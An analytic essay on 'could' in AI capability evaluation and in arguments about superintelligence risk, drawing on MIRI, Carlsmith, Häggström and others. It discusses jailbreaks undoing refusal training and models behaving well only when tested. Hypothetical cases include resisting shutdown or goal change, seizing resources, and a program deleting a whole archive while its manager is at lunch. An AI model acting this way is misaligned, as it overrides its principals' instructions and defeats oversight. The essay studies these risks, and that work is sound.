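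If the model never tries, step 4 gives no sensible verdict. On the logician's reading of "if", the definition is automatically true of such a model, so one that refuses every task would count as able to do them all. Its lack of successes doesn't prove inability either, because it hasn't made any failed attempts. The testers should conclude that they don't yet know whether the model has the capability, and look for conditions under which it does try.

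Harding and Sharadin think they will usually find some. Developers often teach models to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This training changes the weights relatively little, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour. A little more training easily undoes it, and so do *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round refusals. Harding and Sharadin infer that the training mostly leaves the model as likely as before to succeed when it tries, but makes it try less often.

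When a jailbreak gets a model to give the chemistry, the model does so with its actual weights. So it could give the chemistry both if willing and given its preferences, over any range of situations that includes that prompt.

But if the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt would ever produce an attempt, Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is the same problem as in the example of Larry and the red sweets. They aren't sure that "if it tried" has a definite meaning in such a case, but they mention the remedy from Mandelkern and colleagues, which restricts the conditional to practically available actions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that, for a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it.

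That remedy would make a claim about ability depend on propensity, and so lose a useful distinction. Imagine two models that refuse to discuss the poison under every prompt. The first has the chemistry somewhere in its weights, and the second never met it in training. Someone who stole both sets of weights and trained the refusals away would get a recipe from the first and nonsense from the second. If we say that both models are "unable" to explain the poison, we leave out what the thief would most like to know. It is better to say that the first could explain it if willing but not given its preferences, and that the second couldn't on either reading. (This assumes that the first model's refusals come from something like a ranking. If they came from something like the office program's filter, they would survive a change of ranking, and at present testers can rarely tell which by looking at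 the weights.)

### Where the model ends

Whether a model has a capability depends largely on what testers may vary. Suppose a company adds a filter that catches every harmful reply before the user sees it. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability to produce such replies, but the combined system of model and filter lacks it. Someone using the company's website can change the prompt but not the model or the filter. The claim "It can explain how to make the poison" may therefore be true of the model's weights but not of the website.

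They treat the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention. If a feature stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to tools, gives it a memory and feeds its output back to it, and an elaborate one may be better described as creating a new model. The choice can greatly affect the results. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model with access to tools got 27.3 per cent on a set of questions involving time, while a similar model without tools got 3.9 per cent and a larger one, also without tools, got 0.8 per cent. In another experiment, a scaffold that organised a model's reasoning raised its success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent.

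The test for trying doesn't help draw this boundary. Suppose the scaffold sends every sum to a calculator. The answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes, so they pass the test. Whether we say that the model adds with a calculator or that the model and calculator add together, readers of the results need to know that the calculator was there. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, accordingly divide the description of a tested system into two parts. Its identity conditions include its architecture, parameters and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. Its operational context covers the means of access, the settings, the tools and any limit on tokens or queries.

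Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on much less data. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters, so they hold that fine-tuning produces a different model. They think adjusting a model's weights differs only in degree from training a new model that starts from those weights. On their view, if testers fine-tune the refusing model and the result explains the poison, they have, strictly speaking, learned what the new model can do rather than what the original can do.

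The testers may also have learned something about the original model. If the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the first round of training, Harding and Sharadin count the result as indirect evidence that the ability was already there, and they suggest using the amount of computing to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The result's meaning also depends on what the new training contained. If it was a few dozen polite answers to questions about cookery, the knowledge of chemistry must have come from the old weights, but if it included the chemical recipe, the testers have shown only that the model can learn it.

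### What success, failure and refusal are evidence of

A model has a capability if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries and the successes aren't coincidental. Failure under ten prompts doesn't rule out the capability, because an eleventh might work. Success is therefore stronger evidence for a capability than failure is against it, which is why, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note, people often read the results of tests with scaffolds as lower bounds.

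Failure can still be evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model plainly attempts the chemistry under every kind of prompt and scaffold that skilled testers can devise, and its answers are wrong each time, it probably doesn't know the chemistry. A hundred refusals wouldn't support that conclusion, because a model might refuse whether or not it knew the answer. More generally, when a model withholds effort, a low score may reflect either inability or the lack of effort.

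Refusals are better evidence of propensity, because they show directly what the model does when people ask in that way. But a model that refuses in all of 300 independent trials could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 1 per cent, and its refusals are weaker evidence of how it would respond to other wordings, and weaker still for other scaffolds. Harding and Sharadin agree that people often want to know how often a model will do something, not just whether it can, and recommend that in those cases testers measure and report how often it tries.

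### What a user can do with it

The claim that a model can write malware is different from the claim that inexperienced programmers can write malware using the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that the second may be true when the first is false. A model that never produces a working program might still explain error messages well enough for a beginner to finish one. Conversely, a model may be able to write excellent malware, but only in response to one peculiar prompt that no beginner would think of, so beginners still couldn't use it to write malware.

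The two claims call for different experiments. To compare what two models can do, Harding and Sharadin would give each the prompts and settings that suit it best, since a prompt that helps one may hinder the other. The designers of HELM, a large evaluation project for language models, instead gave every model the same prompts and argued that the choice of prompt is part of how users behave. Using the same prompts is a reasonable way to estimate what people will get from a model without special tricks, but it can underrate what the model can do. Researchers have to study users to find out what they can achieve with a model. Carro and colleagues separate studies of real-world impact from capability evaluations because impact studies typically involve human subjects and treat the AI system's help as an intervention whose effect has to be measured.

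What a user can do with a model also depends on two sets of preferences. Whether a beginner can get malware from a model that would rather refuse depends on what he knows how to ask and how the model responds to those requests, so we can't determine this by evaluating only the model's competence.

### Putting numbers on a propensity

A model's propensities are its tendencies to behave in certain ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast them with capabilities in Harding and Sharadin's sense. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrain from giving the instructions. They expect propensities to matter more as models become able to do more dangerous things.

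In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure tendencies such as caution. They start by observing that a model can't be too good at arithmetic but can be too cautious or too reckless. One of their questions offers a certain 10 dollars, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, or a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second is best. A very cautious model takes the 10 dollars, and a reckless one gambles on the 500.

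They place a model's attitude to risk, θ, on a scale on which −3 is extreme risk-seeking and +3 is extreme caution. Each question has a band, from l to u, within which a model is likely to answer correctly. For the question about the three offers, the band runs from −3 to 1. The probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ)) / σ(kr)²,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases, and r is half the width of the band. The number k sets how sharply P falls at the edges, and is larger for narrow bands. The division makes P equal to 1 in the middle of the band. With their formula for k at its basic setting, a model at −1 is certain to choose the second offer. The probability is about 0.90 for a model at 0, 0.54 for one at 1, and only 0.04 for one at 3. If u is infinite, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula turns into a standard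 one for measuring capability.

The experiment covered four propensities: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. For each, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer would probably reflect a tendency and not a lack of ability. Easy questions thus isolate propensity, whereas Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards non-attempts to isolate competence. The language model GPT-4.1 assigned the bands using written rubrics. Twelve other models then answered the questions, once without special instructions and once under each of seven instructions that pushed them towards a level from −3 to +3. The estimate of θ is the value that makes a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

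Without instructions, the models differed a good deal. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk, near the reckless end. With instructions, the measured level usually tracked the requested one, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was harder to shift. Only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 on it, and one had a correlation of just 0.12.

A measured propensity is therefore a property of a model under a particular prompt. The difference in behavior between prompts doesn't show that the models' preferences changed, since a model with a fixed preference for following instructions would behave the same way. But a claim about what a model could do given its preferences has to state which instructions the model might receive, or the claim will be wrong when someone tells the model to take risks.

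Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They trained a classifier on 18 ratings of the abilities each question requires, then trained it again with propensity ratings added. Its score was the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One test used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.689 for models under the neutral instruction. On six existing tests, including the SAT and the LSAT, adding ratings for the three propensities other than colour preference raised the score by 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a test left out of its training data, a gain unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0068). When the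 training data included questions from the same test, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

These gains are small, and most of the models were small or already old by 2026. The experiment also defines success as a correct answer, so the results support the claim that propensities affect scores but don't measure how often any model would do something harmful. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when models act over long periods or deal with people, and leave those settings to future work.

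### Asking a model what it would do

Many safety tests for models also consist of questions with fixed answers. A typical question briefly describes a situation, such as babysitting a child, and asks the model whether it would keep the child safe or expose the child to something lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that we can't infer from the answers how an AI agent, a language model working inside a scaffold, would behave. The inference assumes that the agent would act the way the bare model says it would, and that it would act the same way in real situations as in described ones.

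They compare two versions of the same event. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. In the other version, an agent working at a company would see messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email about the next day's upgrade. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade meant its own replacement. Nobody would offer it a choice of two options, and it could act in many small, harmless-looking steps. The agent differs from the model answering the questionnaire in its input, its possible actions, its exchanges with its surroundings and its internal processing.

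Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models behaved differently in chat than as agents. In one, models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests as agents, without any jailbreak. In another, standard training with human feedback made a badly behaved model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent. Both researchers call this evidence preliminary and regard the size of the gap as an open question. The evidence shows that a model's chat answers can be a bad guide to how it acts, though models that give better answers may still tend to be better-behaved agents.

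They have another argument that doesn't depend on comparing models with agents. Language models often change their answers when a question is reworded without any change in meaning. If a model says that it would copy itself under one description of a situation and that it wouldn't under an equivalent one, at least one of those statements is false. Harding and Sharadin's test supports the same conclusion, because an answer that changes with irrelevant wording isn't directed at reporting what the model would do.

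Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that testers should put agents in realistic situations with real opportunities to misbehave, and watch what they do. They also want evidence that a test detects what it is meant to detect. Researchers can check this by training a model to have a known bad tendency and seeing whether the test detects it across a variety of scaffolds and situations. If it doesn't, passing the test is no reason for confidence in a model. Detecting the tendency is only partial evidence that the test works, because a model trained to misbehave everywhere will also misbehave in the test, while a model that recognises tests may behave well in them and differently afterwards.

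## Arguments about AI that change when "could" is made precise

Testers can try to measure what a model would succeed at if it tried separately from what it tends to do. People arguing about AI systems that nobody has built can't measure either, and they often use "could" for both. Their conclusions may then depend on the word changing meaning partway through the argument. Rewriting the argument without "could" is an easy way to check for this.

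### The rewriting test

1. Find every "could", "can" and "able" in the argument, along with words such as "harmless" that imply one.
2. Replace them all with could-if-willing, then check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows.
3. Do the same with could-given-preferences, stating the range of situations.

Here is an argument about the office program on an ordinary morning. The program could delete the archive. If a program could delete an archive, the archive will be gone by noon. So the archive will be gone by noon.

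No single reading of "could" makes both premises true. If "could" means could-if-willing, the program could delete the archive. But it could have done so on every earlier morning too, and the archive is still there, so the second premise is false. If "could" means could-given-preferences and the range is only this morning, an archive that the program could delete will be gone by noon, but this program couldn't delete it. If the range also includes mornings with a spreading fault, the program could delete the archive, but nothing follows about this morning.

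An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion. It may need only one more premise, connecting what the agent could do if willing with what it wants. Whoever makes the argument can use both readings of "could" if they state that premise and have evidence for it. Sometimes "could" means "might, for all we know" or "somebody could use it to", and neither reading fits. In those cases, it is best to write out the intended meaning in full.

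### It could kill everyone

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking. A simple argument against building one goes like this:

1. A superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. If an AI could kill everyone, building it would be fatal.
3. So building a superintelligence would be fatal.

Premise 1 is usually a claim about what the AI could do if willing. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supports it by comparing a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat the rest of the world for the same reason a modern army would defeat a medieval one.

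Even this premise depends on more than intelligence. Could-if-willing holds the agent's equipment and surroundings fixed, and MIRI accepts that a superintelligence buried deep underground without a network connection could do no harm, though it would also be useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live far apart in very different circumstances and some might adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

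Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 is still false on the same reading. A surgeon could kill the patient on the table if she wanted to, but that doesn't make the operation fatal. On the could-given-preferences reading, premise 2 is true as long as the range includes only situations that the AI will meet. Premise 1 then depends on what the AI wants, which we can't infer from how fast it thinks. The argument lacks the premise that a superintelligence would have preferences that lead it to kill everyone in some situation it will meet.

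MIRI states this premise openly. It separately claims that a misaligned superintelligence (one without the goals its developers intended) "will be motivated" to wipe out humanity and that it "will be able to". Much of the essay supports the claim about motives, in roughly three steps.

- An AI that can complete long and difficult projects has to keep pursuing its aim when something gets in the way. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans all the time but never goes easy on an opponent. For an AI like this, people who try to switch it off or change its goals are obstacles.
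- Developers can't reliably choose what that aim will be, because current training rewards behaviour and has no method for putting a particular goal into a system. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, but it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which they now satisfy with junk food.
- Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals. The AI needn't hate anyone. It could kill people by using up what they live on, or by building so many machines that their waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable.

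Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reviewed MIRI's essay, also rely on a premise about motives in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, although its title might suggest that ability alone is enough for catastrophe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes their central concern to be that current training gives AIs a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to produce highly rated behaviour in training but would lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations.

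Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, thinks that AIs will probably have strange drives but doubts that this dooms everyone. He grants that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could, the result would be almost worthless to people. He thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option to seize power, and that this can work even if its motives for rejecting power are quite alien. He notes that image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, yet are reliable enough for practical use.

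Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also finds gaps in the premise about motives, though she says they may be fillable. One is that an AI can have a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. It might work to make Walmart profitable much as a good manager would, with forecasts and business plans, and never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. Another is that a small mistake in an AI's values may not be disastrous. Some people fear it would be, because leaving out a single human value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks very wrong, but children make that mistake when they draw from memory, while systems trained on photographs of faces hardly ever do.

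MIRI compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Like the theorems on power-seeking, this comparison counts possibilities, so it also needs a claim about which goals training is likely to produce. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum essay, criticises a similar move from possible to likely in arguments that use the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others argued for the thesis by showing that such combinations are possible in theory, but people often cite it as a reason to think that bad goals are likely. Software engineers overwhelmingly don't want to wipe out the world, so they aren't choosing an AI's goals at random. MIRI would answer that good intentions don't help much without a method for carrying them out.

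The ambiguity in "could" doesn't refute this argument, but it exposes a premise about motives that the argument's best-known defenders already try to support. Critics can't answer them just by saying that "could" doesn't mean "would", because the disagreement is about what training does to an AI's motives. The premise also leaves out disasters that result from users' motives. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy and works exactly as intended.

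### It could cure diseases

The case for building a superintelligence often has the same form:

1. A superintelligence could cure most diseases.
2. If an AI could cure most diseases, building it would bring the cures.
3. So building a superintelligence would bring cures for most diseases.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, observe that some people who believe superintelligent AI is coming and will be out of human control conclude that humanity is in danger, while others, notably the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect good things. If ability alone justified the hope, it would also justify the fear. Anyone who rejects the argument about killing everyone because it leaves out motives should reject the hopeful argument for the same reason.

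The two missing premises need different support, however. On MIRI's account, an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of nearly any large project, so indifference is enough. Hardly any project would cure malaria by accident, so the AI or the people directing it must aim for a cure. But developers and patients want cures and will ask for them, whereas very few people want everyone dead. If the AI does what people ask, it doesn't need its own interest in medicine.

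The missing premise is therefore that a superintelligence would follow instructions, at least when the instruction is to cure a disease. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this for AIs of intermediate ability. He thinks people may be able to get a great deal of useful work from them safely if they follow instructions about as reliably as current models do. MIRI thinks nobody could safely use a superintelligence with the wrong goals for any complex real-world task. A cancer research programme would be such a task. So the optimist and the pessimist need answers to many of the same questions about training.

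Premise 1 also needs qualification. MIRI concedes that a civilisation that thinks 10,000 times faster won't necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster. A new drug has to be tested in patients, whose bodies respond at the usual speed, and then somebody has to manufacture it and pay for it. A willing superintelligence might design the drug in an afternoon and still need years and many other people to cure the disease.

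Here too, the ambiguity exposes a premise that needs support. It gives no reason to think that the cures won't come.

### It could understand what we meant

Some people think that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be too clever to misinterpret its instructions.

1. A superintelligence could understand what we meant by our instructions.
2. If an AI could understand what we meant, it would do what we meant.
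3. So a superintelligence would do what we meant.

Premise 1 is hard to deny, and the AI would probably use this ability whatever its goals were, since understanding people would help it both work with them and deceive them. The difficulty is in premise 2.

Suppose a manager tells a program to clear out the archive. She means the 200 duplicate files, and the program correctly predicts this. But its utility function gives it one point for every file it removes, and the archive also holds 9,800 other files. Doing what she meant would score 200, while removing everything scores 10,000, so the program removes everything. It may even use its understanding of her to choose a time when she is at lunch. The program could have done what she meant if willing, because it knew which files she had in mind, but it couldn't have done so given its preferences while the larger score was available.

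People in this debate sum up the problem as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". This genie understands the wish perfectly but acts on some other preference, whereas a genie in a story that grants a wish in some horrible way is usually stupid or spiteful.

Telling an AI to do what people mean works only if the AI already gives weight to what people mean, which is the preference the instruction was meant to supply. If programmers have to write that preference before the system can understand them, its later understanding comes too late to help, because by then it will evaluate any correction to its preferences by the preferences it already has.

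According to a related argument, a dangerous AI of this kind couldn't exist, because an AI that drugged everyone in order to "make people happy" would have misunderstood a simple instruction, and an AI that stupid couldn't outwit the human race. This assumes that the AI did the wrong thing because it didn't understand. The manager's program also did the wrong thing, though it understood perfectly. Testers make the same mistake when they treat a model's refusal as proof of ignorance.

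Language models acquire understanding and goals in a different order from humans. Carlsmith points out that they first learn from human writing, so they need to understand what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in training. He agrees that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. By contrast, people couldn't have evolved the goal of spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept.

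Carlsmith also notes that fairly basic training has made current models mostly helpful, and that they behave reasonably well in situations that differ from their training. He complains that people who worry about AI often count incidents like the misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence that good motives are hard to instil, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. MIRI is less convinced by good behaviour, because an AI can act docile when that suits it without being docile. Both are discussing the right kind of evidence, though, because a model's behaviour bears directly on what it wants, whereas a high score on a comprehension test does not.

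This argument fails in its original form because of the ambiguity. Its appeal was that it seemed to derive good behaviour from intelligence alone, without considering motives. Someone can repair it by adding that training makes AIs care about what people mean, but Carlsmith and MIRI disagree about that claim, and we can't settle it by pointing to an AI's intelligence.

### It could reflect on its goals

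Müller and Cannon find a different ambiguity in what they call the standard argument for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

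Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis. Its "can" means that agents with every combination of intelligence and goals are possible. This fits neither reading, because both are about what a particular agent is able to do.

Müller and Cannon think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. In their reading, premise 1 requires *general* intelligence, which is human intelligence but more of it. Premise 2 requires *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. They accept each premise in its own sense, but then the conclusion doesn't follow.

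Müller and Cannon also try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means instrumental intelligence, premise 1 is doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any person, and they are not dangerous, because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to consider more than the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon to allow that a program could realise this but not that some things matter more than winning at Go.

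With general intelligence, they think premise 2 is in difficulty. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A superintelligence could do any kind of thinking that people can do.
2. People can reflect on their goals and revise them.
3. So a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them.
4. So we can't assume that a superintelligence would go along with just any goal.

The rewriting test shows a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 follows if it is read as "the AI would succeed at revising its goals if it wanted to." Step 4 requires some reason to think the AI would want to, given its goals.

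The mathematician Olle Häggström concentrates on this gap in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and he expects that it sometimes would. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and the standard it has is its present goal. If an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be the one it already has. For the same reason, the office program would decline an edit that made it want the archive gone.

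Häggström also describes a case in which the AI does change its goal. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as a mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. The office program would likewise accept its edit if that were the only way to save the office's other records. Both agents could revise their goals given their preferences, but only over a range that includes threats or bargains of this kind. (Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for agents that follow functional decision theory, a controversial theory of choice intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail.)

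He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing between considering a statement and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be less likely than a fool to conclude that it is. It could also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If that means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false as long as killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI may agree and carry on, because it cares only about Go. The line between the thoughts that affect what it does and those that don't is therefore not arbitrary, since being switched off affects how many games it wins and the importance of other things doesn't.

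Häggström grants that one set of assumptions would close the gap. Suppose there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. Then a superintelligence that reflected on its goals would give up paperclips unless morality happened to require them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but admits that his argument is partly circular, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible and the Tall Order implies that many are not. He can't rule out the Tall Order, so he concludes that it lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

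The Tall Order also would not guarantee that people survive. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström borrows an example from Bostrom, a morality on which only pleasure matters. An AI that acted on it would have a strong reason to turn human brains, and everything else, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

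His reply is strongest for an agent that has a definite final goal and judges every change by it. People are not like that, and Häggström suggests that we revise our goals partly because we don't clearly know what they are. Trained models may be similar. But revising muddled goals need not improve them. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its preferences about oranges and pears conflict, so it decides to value the two fruits equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

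In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion of their paper, Müller and Cannon said they assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. A reader replied that this assumption isn't enough, since AIs might all conclude that humans are evil beings who have enslaved them. Another reader objected to the phrase "would be out of human control" in the standard argument, because most people who worry about AI believe only that it *could* be. Müller and Cannon agreed that they had meant "definitely", and that the argument might take a different form without that word.

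Confusing the ability to revise a goal with the disposition to revise it weakens Müller and Cannon's objection more than it weakens the standard argument. But their objection does reveal an unstated premise in the standard argument, that a highly intelligent AI would keep whatever goal it had. Häggström gives a good reason to believe this of utility maximisers, but it remains an open question for systems without a clear final goal.

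### It could not bring itself to harm us

People also use "could not" to reassure.

1. This AI could not bring itself to harm us.
2. Anything that could not harm us is harmless.
3. So this AI is harmless.

Premise 1 includes the phrase "bring itself to", but premise 2 omits it. Premise 1 is about what the AI is willing to do, like Luther's "I can do no other". Premise 2 is plausible if "could not harm us" means "would fail to harm us even if it tried". But if "could not" has that meaning in premise 1, premise 1 is false of any AI with enough skill and access.

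Four versions of the office program show the difference: the original, the one that values the other records at only 12, the one with the filter, and one that has no permission to delete files. Suppose an intruder changes the value of losing the archive from −5 to 30 in each.

| Program | Deletes the archive on an ordinary morning? | Deletes it to stop a spreading fault? | Deletes it on an ordinary morning after the edit? |
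|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | Yes |
| Values other records at 12 | No | No | Yes |
| Has a filter | No | No | No |
| Has no permission | No | No | No |

On ordinary mornings all four leave the archive alone, so their logs would look the same. The version that values the other records at 12 is the most misleading. It won't delete the archive even to stop a fault, so an engineer who studied its scores might well call it safe. After the intruder changes one number, it deletes the archive the next morning, because 30 is more than 10. The same edit makes no difference to the program without permission, whose safety never depended on its preferences. (An intruder who could also grant permission or remove the filter would need to make one more change.)

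A trained model's preferences can change without any intruder, for example when its developer trains it further for some unrelated purpose.

Sometimes a change of situation or belief is enough to change what an agent does, even though what it fundamentally wants stays the same. MIRI describes a tiger whose trainer has taught it not to eat him. The tiger has learned to associate certain behaviour with certain results, but not to care about the trainer's life. If he forgets to feed it, its hunger may become stronger than the association. A slightly cleverer tiger wouldn't need to be hungry, because it could work out that killing him would end the threat of the whip.

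MIRI thinks tests can't settle whether a superintelligence is like the tiger, because testers can't safely give it a real chance to take over. It compares such tests to letting a candidate for high office win a board game, while she knows you are watching, to judge whether she would abuse power.

Carlsmith's proposal also relies on an AI's unwillingness to do harm, but he states it more carefully. The AI must reject harmful options on any dangerous input it actually receives. This is a could-given-preferences claim limited to those inputs, and developers can try to make it true by improving the AI's motives or by keeping some inputs away from it. He doesn't infer that the AI would be harmless. He acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might look for the nearest harmful strategy its scruples don't rule out, and thinks relying on the scruples of strange AIs smarter than us would be extremely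 dangerous.

So the ambiguity does refute this argument. If we added the premises that the AI's preferences will never change and that it will refuse to cause harm in every situation it meets, we could conclude that it won't harm anyone. But it still wouldn't be harmless in the way that a program without permission to delete files is harmless to the archive. A company that thinks its model is incapable of harm has little reason to guard the weights, but if the model is only unwilling, anyone who steals them may be able to change its preferences.

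## When an unused capability adds to expected harm

A company whose model is able but unwilling to do harm still has to decide how much to spend on guarding it. To decide, the company needs a rough idea of how likely harm is, which depends partly on what the model could do if willing and partly on what it prefers.

Suppose an observer is unsure which of several utility functions an agent has. For each utility function u, she estimates how likely the agent is to have u, how likely an agent with u is to attempt the harm, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. She multiplies the three figures for each u and adds up the results:

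P(harm) = Σ P(u) × P(attempt | u) × P(success | u, attempt).

Σ means "add up over every u", and the vertical bar means "given". Could-if-willing ability affects the last factor. The middle factor puts a probability on a could-given-preferences claim, because it depends on how likely the agent is to meet a situation where its preferences lead it to act.

Now suppose that she knows the agent's preferences for certain, that they will never change, and that they would not lead it to do harm in any situation that may arise. The sum then has one term, and because its middle factor is zero, the probability of harm is zero, however capable the agent is.

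Nobody is in that position with a trained model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the problem in much the same way, separating tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for the propensity to use them. The propensity tests are needed to judge how likely harm is. It adds that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that developers often discover unexpected ones after release.

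The last factor has to be the success rate among attempts, not a raw score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Its raw score already reflects that low tendency, so multiplying the score by the chance that it tries would count the tendency twice.

### Working the numbers

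Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI system has harmful preferences. If it has them, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will act on them, and an 80 per cent chance that it will succeed if it does. The probability of harm from the system's own preferences is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent.

She also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that an outsider will capture the system, perhaps by stealing a copy and retraining it, and that the outsider would then succeed in doing harm half the time. That gives a 1 per cent chance of harm, whatever the system's original preferences. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one of them is 1 − 0.996 × 0.99, or about 1.4 per cent.

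| Change | Harm from its own preferences | Harm from capture | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Halve the credence in harmful preferences, the chance of acting or the system's chance of success | 0.2% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Halve the chance of capture or the outsider's chance of success | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Halve both chances of success | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Even if the system's preferences were proven benign, the 1 per cent from capture would remain. A capability that the system would never use can therefore account for most of the danger. Removing the capability reduces both chances of success, which is why the last row has the lowest total. But it also prevents beneficial uses. If the office withdraws its program's permission to delete files, no intruder can use that permission, but the program can no longer stop a spreading fault.

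Whether the two harms are independent matters little when their probabilities are this small. The probability of at least one would still be 1.4 per cent if they could never happen together, and 1 per cent if the rarer one happened only alongside the other.

### More ways for the sum to rise above zero

Preferences may change after the observer has checked them. If the developer retrains the system ten times, and each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of making benign preferences harmful, the chance that at least one round does so is about 1 per cent. That roughly doubles her original credence that the system's preferences are harmful.

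A mistake can lead a system to use a harmful capability even if its preferences never change. Suppose that on one morning in 10,000, a faulty monitoring tool falsely reports that the archive is about to destroy the other records, and the office program deletes the archive to protect them. Over a year of 250 working mornings, the chance that the program wrongly deletes the archive is about 2.5 per cent. An engineer estimating expected harm has to include this risk even if she has confirmed that the program's utility function is exactly what she intended.

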